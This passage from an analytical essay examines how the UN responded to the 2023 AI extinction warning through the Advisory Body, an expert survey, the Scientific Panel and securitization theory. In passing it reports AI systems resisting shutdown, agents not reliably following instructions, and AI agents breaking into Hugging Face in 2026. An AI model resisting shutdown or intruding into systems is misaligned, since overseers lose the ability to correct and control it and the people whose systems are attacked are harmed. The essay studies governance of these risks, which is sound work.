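- The environmental entry concerns energy, water and minerals.

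The classification has no heading for humanity as a whole, which was the subject of the extinction statement, or for an AI that escapes human control. The closest entry is "loss of human autonomy", which is listed with manipulation and unfair sentencing as a threat to personal dignity. This is partly because the method was to ask who is most exposed, which works well for harms that fall unevenly, but extinction would affect everyone. The warning could therefore drop out of the classification without any member having rejected it.

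The report gave military AI much more space. The members wrote in a full-page box that machines should not make decisions to kill, asked states to identify clear red lines, and backed Guterres's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which 120 states supported. Separate boxes covered children and AI's effects on society. Bias and inequality recur throughout the report.

The executive summary mentions extinction at the end of a list of fears the members had heard while travelling. They wrote that some people were "wary of darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction", with a footnote linking to the Center for AI Safety's statement. The members said they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and that they would concentrate on near-term matters, "based on science and grounded in fact". That phrase implies that the long-term fears had less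 of a basis in science, though Hinton and Bengio shared them.

The members took loss of control more seriously than extinction. They wrote that nobody understood AI well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution", and said the prospect of uncontrollable systems might be a reason to reconsider creating an agency. But none of the expert sessions they held in the spring of 2024 had loss of control as its title. Three dealt with peace and security, two with agriculture and one with religious communities.

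### What the experts feared in 2024

The office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed experts for the Advisory Body's members from 13 to 25 May 2024, calling the survey the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. It received 348 replies from people of 68 nationalities. The respondents were not a random sample, because the office had invited its own contacts and the members', then asked for referrals in under-represented regions. Half were nationals of Western countries, and about a fifth were American. Slightly more than a third said they had experience training or developing AI.

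In the survey, 74 per cent of respondents expected technical change in AI to speed up over the next eighteen months, and 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned that its harms would become substantially more serious or widespread in that time. They then rated fourteen kinds of harm. The table gives the six that worried the most people and the two that worried the fewest.

| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
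|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalized groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% |
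| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 38% |

The members could cite these answers to support their priorities, since the experts worried most about what people would do with AI. But the survey did not measure support for the extinction statement. Extinction was not among the fourteen harms, and the questions covered the eighteen months to November 2025, while many signatories feared systems they did not expect to exist by then. A person could believe that AI might one day end humanity and still answer "not concerned".

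More surprisingly, respondents from outside the West gave unintended autonomous actions an average of 3.28 on a five-point scale, against 2.95 among Western respondents. This suggests that fear of uncontrolled AI is not confined mainly to the rich countries that build it. African experts were the most concerned about AI's harms overall, and women were more worried than men about every kind of harm.

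Some respondents foresaw the risk from AI agents, which act with little supervision and would bring the issue of loss of control before the Security Council two years later. Among those very concerned about unintended harms, one in six expected agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, eight months after the period the survey covered.

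### Seven recommendations

The members' main argument for acting through the UN was that most governments had no part in existing efforts. They examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, among them the G20's principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit. Seven wealthy countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries had joined none. The members made seven recommendations in September 2024:

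1. **An international scientific panel.** Independent experts would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and special reports when new dangers emerged. One model was the IPCC, and another was the UN committee that assesses the effects of atomic radiation.
2. **A policy dialogue.** Governments, companies and others would meet twice a year, once mainly on opportunities and once mainly on risks, to compare rules and discuss the panel's findings. States could voluntarily report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.
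3. **A standards exchange.** Standards bodies, companies and scientists would keep a register of definitions and of ways to measure AI systems, because words such as "safety" and "fairness" had no agreed meaning. They would also identify missing standards.
4. **A capacity development network.** Linked training centres would offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs. None of the world's hundred most powerful computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country.
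5. **A global fund.** Governments and companies would contribute money, computing time or models for countries that could not obtain them otherwise. Even a modest fund, the members thought, could pay for smaller systems, such as one that trained farmers in their own language.
6. **A global data framework.** A UN body such as the Commission on International Trade Law would lead work on common definitions, records of where training data came from, and model contracts for sharing it. The framework would create no new legal rights over data.
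7. **An AI office in the UN Secretariat.** A small staff, partly on loan from other agencies, would support the other six proposals and advise the Secretary-General.

The second and seventh recommendations came closest to the developers' concerns by suggesting that the office start the dialogue with "risk thresholds and safety frameworks", meaning the points at which an AI system becomes too dangerous and the rules that then apply. Governments would compare their approaches without having to adopt a common limit.

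The seven proposals would have imposed no obligations on anyone. The body's members had complained that compliance with AI principles "often rests on voluntarism", yet they relied on voluntary incident reports, voluntary contributions and model contracts. They defended this approach as what governments might realistically achieve within a year. They also wanted the new office to focus on civilian AI, so the new structure would not have covered the weapons their report discussed for a page.

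Global Partners Digital, a digital policy group, welcomed the process in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) as a useful opportunity for the UN to coordinate a fragmented field. The group had supported the members' work throughout, so it was not a neutral observer.

### From the report to the General Assembly

On 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out, world leaders at the UN's Summit of the Future adopted by consensus the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology in general. Negotiators could have taken little from a document published so late, so the Advisory Body's influence on the Compact must have come mostly through its interim report and its members' briefings to member states in January, March and April.

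The Compact included a commitment to create an independent international scientific panel on AI (Onmanorama, 2026). After further negotiations, the General Assembly set up the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, which correspond to the first two recommendations. Governments had started by building a shared scientific understanding, which the interim report ranked as the least demanding task.

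The Assembly's decision did not create the fund, the training network or the data framework. Those proposals would have required rich countries and companies to share money, computing power or data, whereas a panel and a meeting cost little and bind nobody. The demand behind the proposals returned in November 2026 in the Russian-sponsored draft on wider access to AI, which divided the Assembly's Second Committee. Governments also spaced the dialogues more widely than the members had proposed. The first was in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027.

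The Panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*). They serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company (Reuters summary in The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). In principle, this independence answers the objection to company executives on the Advisory Body. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

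### The Scientific Panel's first findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. The report's central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel grouped its findings into seven areas, including health and education, the economy, security, human rights and child safety.

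The Panel's study gave more prominence to control than the Advisory Body had. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* lists the study's findings that reliable ways to keep control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet in Iraq, reported that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. In September, shortly before Bengio addressed the Security Council, the Panel followed the study with a brief on loss of human control.

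Much of the preliminary report was still about the harms the Advisory Body had put first. More than a billion people used conversational AI every week. The Panel linked chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and described the circulation of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Most countries, including advanced economies, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable new models.

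Bengio made the strongest statement about catastrophe in the press release. He said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Shein presented much the same claim as the conclusion of the whole assessment. Newspapers had done something similar in June 2023, when they credited Guterres with the warning he was quoting, though Bengio had better standing to speak for the Panel than Guterres did for the signatories.

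Bengio's sentence means that no one has proved AI safe. It doesn't include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, so researchers who think the danger is remote could accept it. The practical issue is who should bear the burden of proof. The Panel touched on this when it observed that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

Guterres drew a firmer conclusion at the launch, saying "We can no longer say we did not know" and telling governments not to wait, according to UN News (2026). In 2023 he had asked them to take other people's warning seriously. Three years later he could cite a body that the General Assembly had created, which made the evidence harder for governments to dismiss as the opinion of companies or campaigners.

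### Ordinary policy or a permanent warning

The Copenhagen School uses the term "desecuritization" for moving an issue out of the language of emergency and back into ordinary politics. The Advisory Body's work fits that description. Its members mentioned extinction as one fear among others, chose to concentrate on near-term risks, and sorted those risks in a way that left out humanity as a whole. They recommended a panel, a forum, a fund and an office in response to the warnings.

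Copenhagen School scholars would not necessarily see this as a failure, since they generally prefer ordinary politics, which leaves room for bargaining and dissent. Most countries were outside the main AI initiatives, and emergency measures would probably have left decisions to the few powerful states already inside them. A critic who believes the signatories would reply that bargaining takes time and that the members themselves had warned against waiting.

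An issue can be desecuritized, or returned to ordinary politics, only if someone has first made it a security emergency. By October 2023 nobody had adopted emergency measures on AI, and most Security Council members had declined to endorse the extinction warning. The Advisory Body therefore kept AI within ordinary politics, where most governments already wanted it, rather than returning it there.

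The other reading is that the Advisory Body preserved the warning by giving it a permanent place in the UN. Before 2025, the Security Council heard about loss of control only when its president invited somebody who feared it, and the press covered the subject when a famous scientist spoke. The Panel must now report every year and can issue briefs between reports. Its assessments reach governments that had never belonged to an AI initiative outside the UN, and they do not depend on a permanent member's choice of speakers.

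This reading credits the Advisory Body with something its members only partly intended. They proposed special reports on new risks and suggested that the Panel commission research into whether the conditions for an agency had arisen. But they did not choose Bengio or decide how much attention control should receive. The technology had also changed, and by July 2026 scientists could point to systems that had resisted being shut down, evidence the members did not have in 2024. A panel with other co-chairs might have reported that evidence too, though perhaps less prominently.

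The Panel also worded the warning differently from the signatories, who had named extinction. It described missing guarantees, inadequate methods of control and gaps in evidence, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call risk-based language. Governments may find such language easier to accept than talk of extinction, but they may also find it easier to postpone acting on it.

The Panel can't make governments act. Its findings go to the Global Dialogue, which can discuss them but cannot bind anyone, and neither institution can inspect a laboratory or delay the release of a model. The Advisory Body took the IPCC as an example, but the IPCC informs negotiations under a climate treaty, and AI has no comparable treaty. The Panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, in time for the New York meeting.

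## Whether an international organization can securitize a threat

Securitization theory began as an account of how governments persuade their own publics that something is a threat. The UN's members are governments that often see one another as the danger. Some scholars have extended the theory to organizations and to threats against humanity, and others have criticised these extensions. None of them studied how the UN handled the extinction warning, so applying their work to 2023 requires inference.

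### Collective securitization

*NATO and the Ukraine Crisis* (Webber and Sperling, 2017) tries to explain why the alliance turned against Russia in 2014. Russia's 2008 war with Georgia and a 2009 Russian exercise that ended with a simulated nuclear strike on Warsaw had alarmed Poland and the Baltic states without changing NATO's policy. Yet within six months of the annexation of Crimea, NATO had adopted a military response, although Ukraine was not a member. Webber and Sperling argue that the alliance itself had declared a threat, a process they call collective securitization.

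In Webber and Sperling's account, the organization makes the securitizing move and its member states are the audience. The two are hard to separate because they bargain repeatedly over what the threat is and what to do about it. For example, NATO officials draft a statement, and the allies negotiate its wording before publication. A member can also start the process, and a very powerful one, such as the United States in NATO, may decide the outcome. But Webber and Sperling think the organization does more than speak for its members, since it supplies a common language and an authority that no single member has.

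They divide the process into six stages. The table applies them to NATO and to the UN.

| Stage | NATO and Russia | The UN and the extinction warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Settled view | Russia as a difficult partner | AI as a useful technology with social costs and military uses |
| 2. Event that upsets it | Annexation of Crimea | A public warning by developers and scientists |
| 3. Securitizing move | Summit declaration of September 2014 | Guterres's remarks, which attributed the claim to others |
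| 4. Members' response | Consensus on a military response | Two of fifteen Council members close to endorsing the warning |
| 5. Common policies | Reassurance for eastern allies and a pledge on defence budgets | No Council decision; a scientific panel and a forum from 2025 |
| 6. New routine | Russia as a threat in everyday language and planning | Regular reports and meetings on AI in general |

Webber and Sperling think an organization can securitize a threat if it has legal and political authority, can set an agenda, makes and carries out common policies, and holds a shared story about security. The Security Council has the first three, at least on paper, but it lacks the shared story. NATO's members formed theirs against an outside adversary, whereas the Council's permanent members include the main adversaries. But Webber and Sperling also expect collective securitization mostly when a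 threat endangers something that states hold in common, and human survival is the clearest example. For the UN in 2023, the theory predicts that the subject would attract attention but that the members would not agree on a threat.

That is roughly what happened. The process was already weak at the second stage, because the extinction statement predicted a disaster rather than reporting one. After a serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the Council discussed loss of control far more directly than before. This supports the theory's emphasis on events, though the Council still adopted no policy.

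The six stages also leave out a difference between NATO and the UN. Russia had no vote in NATO, whereas many of the companies whose systems cause the alarm are American, and the United States has a veto in the Council. Floyd (2018), in *Collective securitisation in the EU*, distinguishes intentional threats, such as terrorism, from those nobody causes, such as natural disasters, and those people cause without intending harm, such as climate change. She argues that people who cause a threat through "harmful neglect" are to blame for it and may owe a larger share of the cost of addressing it. If the developers' warning is right, AI belongs in the third group, and nobody who has read the warning can claim to be unaware of the danger. But at the UN, a state that Floyd would hold responsible could block a Council decision to make it pay.

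Floyd also doubts that members have to agree. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations treated terrorism as a security threat although Malaysia and Indonesia did not accept all the measures. The European Union renewed its sanctions on Russia in 2016 although Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria openly criticised them. Floyd writes that Sperling and Webber later relaxed their own requirement, and now ask only that support reach the organization's threshold for a binding agreement. In the Council, the threshold is nine votes and no veto. Under this test, several elected members could object without preventing securitization, but a United States veto would prevent it.

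Webber and Sperling do not require emergency measures either. NATO's treaty allows it to take military action, so such action is part of its normal business. Christou's *The collective securitization of cyberspace in the European Union* finds that major cyberattacks prompted urgent reviews, but new policies then developed gradually within normal politics. This standard is easier to meet than one that requires exceptional measures, but the UN still falls short of it. The General Assembly's panel and forum are common policies, but governments created them to understand and discuss AI in general, without first agreeing that it endangered human survival.

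### Whether the speaker needs power

One could argue that Guterres could not have been a securitizing actor because a secretary-general has no means of enforcement. The theory offers some support for this. Floyd notes that the Copenhagen School did not accept individuals as securitizing actors, and Webber and Sperling say an organization can act as one only if its members give it the authority.

The best reply is that a securitizing move is a claim, and making a claim requires standing, not force. Vuori quotes two conditions from the Copenhagen School's 1998 book: the speaker must follow the rules of this kind of speech and must "hold a position from which the act can be made". The Secretary-General holds such a position under Article 99, and Guterres addresses the Council as Secretary-General, not as a private individual. NATO's secretary general commands no army, yet Webber and Sperling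 count his statements as part of the alliance's securitizing move, though they give more weight to statements that the members endorse.

Guterres's letter on Gaza in December 2023 is a useful test case. An American veto then blocked the ceasefire he asked for, but it didn't change what he had said.

The objection is stronger as a point about results than about attempts. A government that declares a threat can often act on it at once, whereas a secretary-general depends entirely on the states that listen. This makes a completed securitization unlikely, but whether the Secretary-General attempted one over AI depends on what he claimed and what he asked for.

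### Macrosecuritization and great-power rivalry

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver introduced the idea of macrosecuritization in 2009 for threats on a scale larger than the state. In a macrosecuritization, one overarching danger organizes many smaller security concerns and gives them meaning. If governments accepted that AI might end humanity, for instance, they could present chip controls, cyber defence and talks on autonomous weapons as parts of one effort. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, Buzan and Wæver thought states and civilizations were more durable objects of protection than humanity, perhaps because they have a clearer outsider to define themselves against.

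Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity. His answer, according to the abstracts collected in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that no world body has both the authority and the means to speak for humanity and protect it, so the great powers decide together whether a macrosecuritization succeeds. They choose between "humanity securitization", which presents the danger as a threat to everyone and leaves room for them to agree, and "national securitization", which presents the danger as a rival state and leads each power to put its own strength first.

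According to Sears, three things influence which story wins: the stability of the distribution of power, the strength of the domestic groups promoting each story, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions make fear of the rival greater than fear of the common danger.

He examined three cases:

- **International control of atomic energy, 1942 to 1946.** Governments discussed placing the technology under an international authority, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on one.
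- **The Biological Weapons Convention, 1968 to 1972.** States did conclude a treaty. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that they had first given up their weapons programmes for reasons of national security.
- **Artificial intelligence, from 2014.** Sears was writing while this case was still developing.

Sears died in March 2023, two and a half months before the extinction statement, so he could not have fitted his theory to the UN's response. His theory predicts that the Council's answer would depend on the great powers, each of which would see its rivals as a bigger problem than AI. In another paper, he counted a state as a great power only if it could itself endanger humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI, and only China, Russia and the United States qualified.

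In July 2023, all three behaved much as he would have expected. China complained about developed countries, Russia blamed Western democracies and the United States promoted its own declaration on military AI. None of their delegates presented AI as a danger to humanity that outweighed these disputes, though China mentioned risks beyond human control.

Rivalry does not so easily explain the response of the other twelve members. Gabon, Malta and Switzerland were not competing to build the most powerful AI, yet they did not take up the extinction warning either. Only Mozambique and Ecuador came close. If great-power rivalry had been the only obstacle, many smaller states would probably have endorsed the warning while the great powers resisted it. Sears's theory therefore better explains why the Council would not have acted than why so few members seemed alarmed.

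By September 2026 the record fitted Sears's theory more closely. France and Britain, which are not great powers by his measure, wanted governments to respond to the risks of the most advanced systems, while the United States refused international limits. The US position had changed with its president while the balance of power hardly shifted, so of Sears's three influences, the beliefs of leaders and the strength of domestic groups seem to matter most here.

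Other scholars explain such failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find existing explanations of the failures over nuclear weapons and climate change too disparate, and stress that calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time may run out. This may matter for AI because people who expect dangerous systems decades from now have little reason to set aside today's rivalries. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, attributes the nuclear powers' unwillingness to disarm partly to "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of identity. A government that sees technological leadership as part of that identity might resist limits on AI for the same reason, whatever its rivals did.

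Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more hopeful about national security than Sears was. A state that fears terrorists might use AI to design a biological weapon may order its developers to limit what their models can do, which also protects everyone else. Such measures could even make an international agreement easier to reach. The September 2026 arrangement between the United States and China for handling AI incidents fits this view. But national security concerns can also lead states to race each other and, in an extreme case, to attack a rival's data centres.

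### Riskification

In a 2012 article on climate policy, Olaf Corry coined "riskification" for security politics that requires no emergency, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call risk-based. Corry expected that security would then no longer depend on a threat to survival, that it would share attention with social and economic aims, and that long-term planning would replace emergency action.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the language of threat and of risk in American discussion of AI, in a paper published in the journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. They chose twenty-five speech acts, meaning documents and public statements from sources with the authority or expertise to shape opinion. There were three groups of sources: US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations together with independent experts, and the press, represented by CNN and *The New York Times*.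 The researchers labelled passages with thirty codes, some drawn from the theory and others added after a first reading, then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

The code for risk appeared 1,135 times, about three times as often as the code for threat, which appeared 383 times. The table shows how often each appeared alongside some of the other codes.

| Code | With "risk" | With "threat" |
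|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 66 | 7 |
| Control | 106 | 14 |
| Benefit | 40 | 6 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 |
| Security | 145 | 90 |
| Protection | 27 | 20 |

The vocabulary of risk was more than nine times as common as that of threat for regulation, but less than twice as common for security and protection. If the two vocabularies had been interchangeable, the ratio would have been about three to one in every row. Americans who wrote about AI as a risk thus tended to discuss rules, while those who wrote about it as a threat tended to discuss defence.

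In President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, regulation made up 20 per cent of the codes and militarization less than 2 per cent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation made up 3 per cent and militarization nearly 11 per cent. The report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the institutions' different purposes, and suggest that the change of administration may also have contributed. Their sample is small and entirely American, so it cannot show how other governments speak. The Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks funded the work and employs them both, though they end by recommending ordinary policy over alarm.

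They classify the extinction statement as a threat-based macrosecuritization because it names extinction, compares AI with nuclear war and, in their reading, calls for urgent action. This is debatable, since most of the statement's wording is the language of risk. The label better fits Guterres's June 2023 paraphrase. They class the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, as risk-based, although these also mention "existential risks to humanity". The difference is that these experts asked for research and international governance.

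Riskification predicts that the UN would talk about standards, testing and prevention and set up permanent bodies to monitor the danger, without using emergency powers. It describes what governments said and built better than the other accounts do. Most members of the Council asked for principles or frameworks in July 2023, the Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel and a forum, and by 2026 Guterres wanted a framework for managing AI risks. The extinction warning therefore entered a system that was already inclined to treat dangers as risks to manage.

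The prediction fails in one respect. A risk approach is supposed to lead to precaution, such as safety margins that limit what people may do. The UN's panel can warn but cannot slow or restrict anything, and the Advisory Body's proposals imposed no duties on developers. Governments adopted the vocabulary of risk without accepting the restrictions that usually come with it. Some of what they did is closer to ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found ordinary politics in two of their twenty-five texts, including Antony Blinken's September 2024 remarks on AI and development.

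A shared vocabulary may also hide disagreement. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines official texts on AI published by the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, and measures which words tended to appear within fifteen words of each other. The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, the word most closely tied to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same terms for different things: a product to certify in the European Union, a system to optimise in the United States and an infrastructure to keep in order in China. Some of the contrast may come from the kinds of document they compared, since a European law will mention certification more than a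 strategy paper does. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that Council members meant the same thing when they called for "safe" AI.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also see a limit to what governments can do without declaring a threat. They regard a duty to report the training of large models as normal politics, but they think securitization would probably have to come before governments or an international agency could register, monitor and control all AI above a certain capability. Supporters of the agency proposal can reply that states joined the IAEA by consent. But those states had already seen nuclear weapons used, so the precedent does not show that a mild language of risk would be enough.

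### Who speaks for humanity

In *Existential security*, a response to a 2020 essay by Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to securitizing dangers to humanity at all. Sears had argued that the logic of security stays the same whatever needs protection. Hobson and Corry reply that this logic grew out of national sovereignty and the Cold War, so people who apply it to the whole planet may unknowingly bring in the idea of a global state. They also distrust the word "humanity" because it hides great differences in who causes dangers and who suffers from them. Whoever defines humanity and chooses how to protect it gains power, and Hobson and Corry fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

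Corry applies the criticism to risk as well as threat. Because a risk can be distant and uncertain, a government that treats risks as security matters has no obvious point at which to stop. Hobson and Corry give the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to pervasive surveillance of the planet to prevent any one person from causing a catastrophe.

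If they are right, powerful states or companies should have used the extinction warning at the UN to gain authority, and weaker countries should have resisted. The second prediction has some support, since Brazil and Ghana did not want the Council to take over the subject. But nobody gained new powers through the UN, and the United States, the most powerful state in AI, rejected global governance outright, citing its own sovereignty.

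Sears had already argued that the language of national security could make existential threats worse. If nobody speaks for humanity, governments will speak only about their own security. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the forum that carries Sears's memorial, applies his argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who in 2024 presented AI as a contest that the free world must win. It argues that this story helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes.

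Another reply is Floyd's view that securitization can be morally justified if the threat is real, the thing protected deserves it, the speakers are sincere, the measures are proportionate and they have a reasonable chance of success. This allows one to judge each claim on its merits rather than reject them all. It would have been hard to show that the extinction warning met the first condition in 2023, when experts disagreed about whether the danger was real. Hobson and Corry could still ask who decides whether the conditions are met. In the Council, that decision would depend heavily on five governments, three of which Sears considered capable of destroying humanity.

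### When alarm does not produce a rule

Another criticism is that a strong warning may not achieve its aim. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) is a study of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of almost two hundred organizations that has sought a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. The campaign won the support of more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates and many governments, but after a decade there was no treaty. Campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each succeeded in much less time.

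Solovyeva and Hynek blame "over-securitization". The campaigners gained allies and deepened the public's sense of danger, but by simplifying a complicated kind of weapon and relying on images from science fiction. The term "killer robots" conflates how much of an attack a weapon carries out by itself with whether it follows a script or adapts. A landmine kills without an operator but follows the simplest possible script. Some missile defences work almost independently but are designed to hit missiles, not people. Solovyeva and Hynek think the distorted picture made it easier for opponents to dismiss the campaign. They recommend a more technical debate among experts, aimed at modest rules that most states would accept.

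Applied to the extinction warning, this predicts famous supporters, wide publicity and no rule, with sceptics treating the danger as fantasy. The first three predictions came true. There is also evidence that sceptics treated the danger as fantasy. Albania's ambassador spoke of "alarmist" voices in 2023, and in 2026 Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that he objected to images from science fiction. The term "AI" is also even broader than "killer robots", ranging from translation software to systems nobody has built.

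It is much less clear that alarm prevented an agreement. Solovyeva and Hynek compare weapons that differ in many ways besides the tone of the campaigns against them, and states that build autonomous weapons have their own reasons to oppose a ban. Solovyeva and Hynek also accept that a clear message about the dangers may have been the only way to get a quick ban. At the UN, the United States objected to global rules on AI by citing sovereignty and progress, not exaggerated warnings. More careful language has not produced binding rules either, although the scientific panel has been using it only since July 2026.

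### How well the accounts fit

The UN's response in 2023 is not enough to decide between these accounts, because all of them are consistent with the fact that nobody adopted emergency measures that year. They differ over why, and later events help distinguish them.

Riskification fits best from 2023 to 2025, when most governments treated AI as something to study and regulate. It also accounts for the many members who had no part in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. It fits less well in September 2026, when Yoshua Bengio told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat", and it does not explain why precaution remained voluntary. Sears's theory does explain this, since the states able to impose limits were competing with each other. The theory is weaker for 2023, when even states outside the competition had not accepted the danger.

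Webber and Sperling's stages help show where the process stopped, but their theory is based on an alliance reacting to a country outside it, whereas two of the Council's permanent members are home to the leading AI companies. What Hobson and Corry feared did not happen at the UN, largely because no government or company gained the power that worried them. If the Council ever adopted binding controls on AI, Hobson and Corry's question about who decides would be much harder to avoid.
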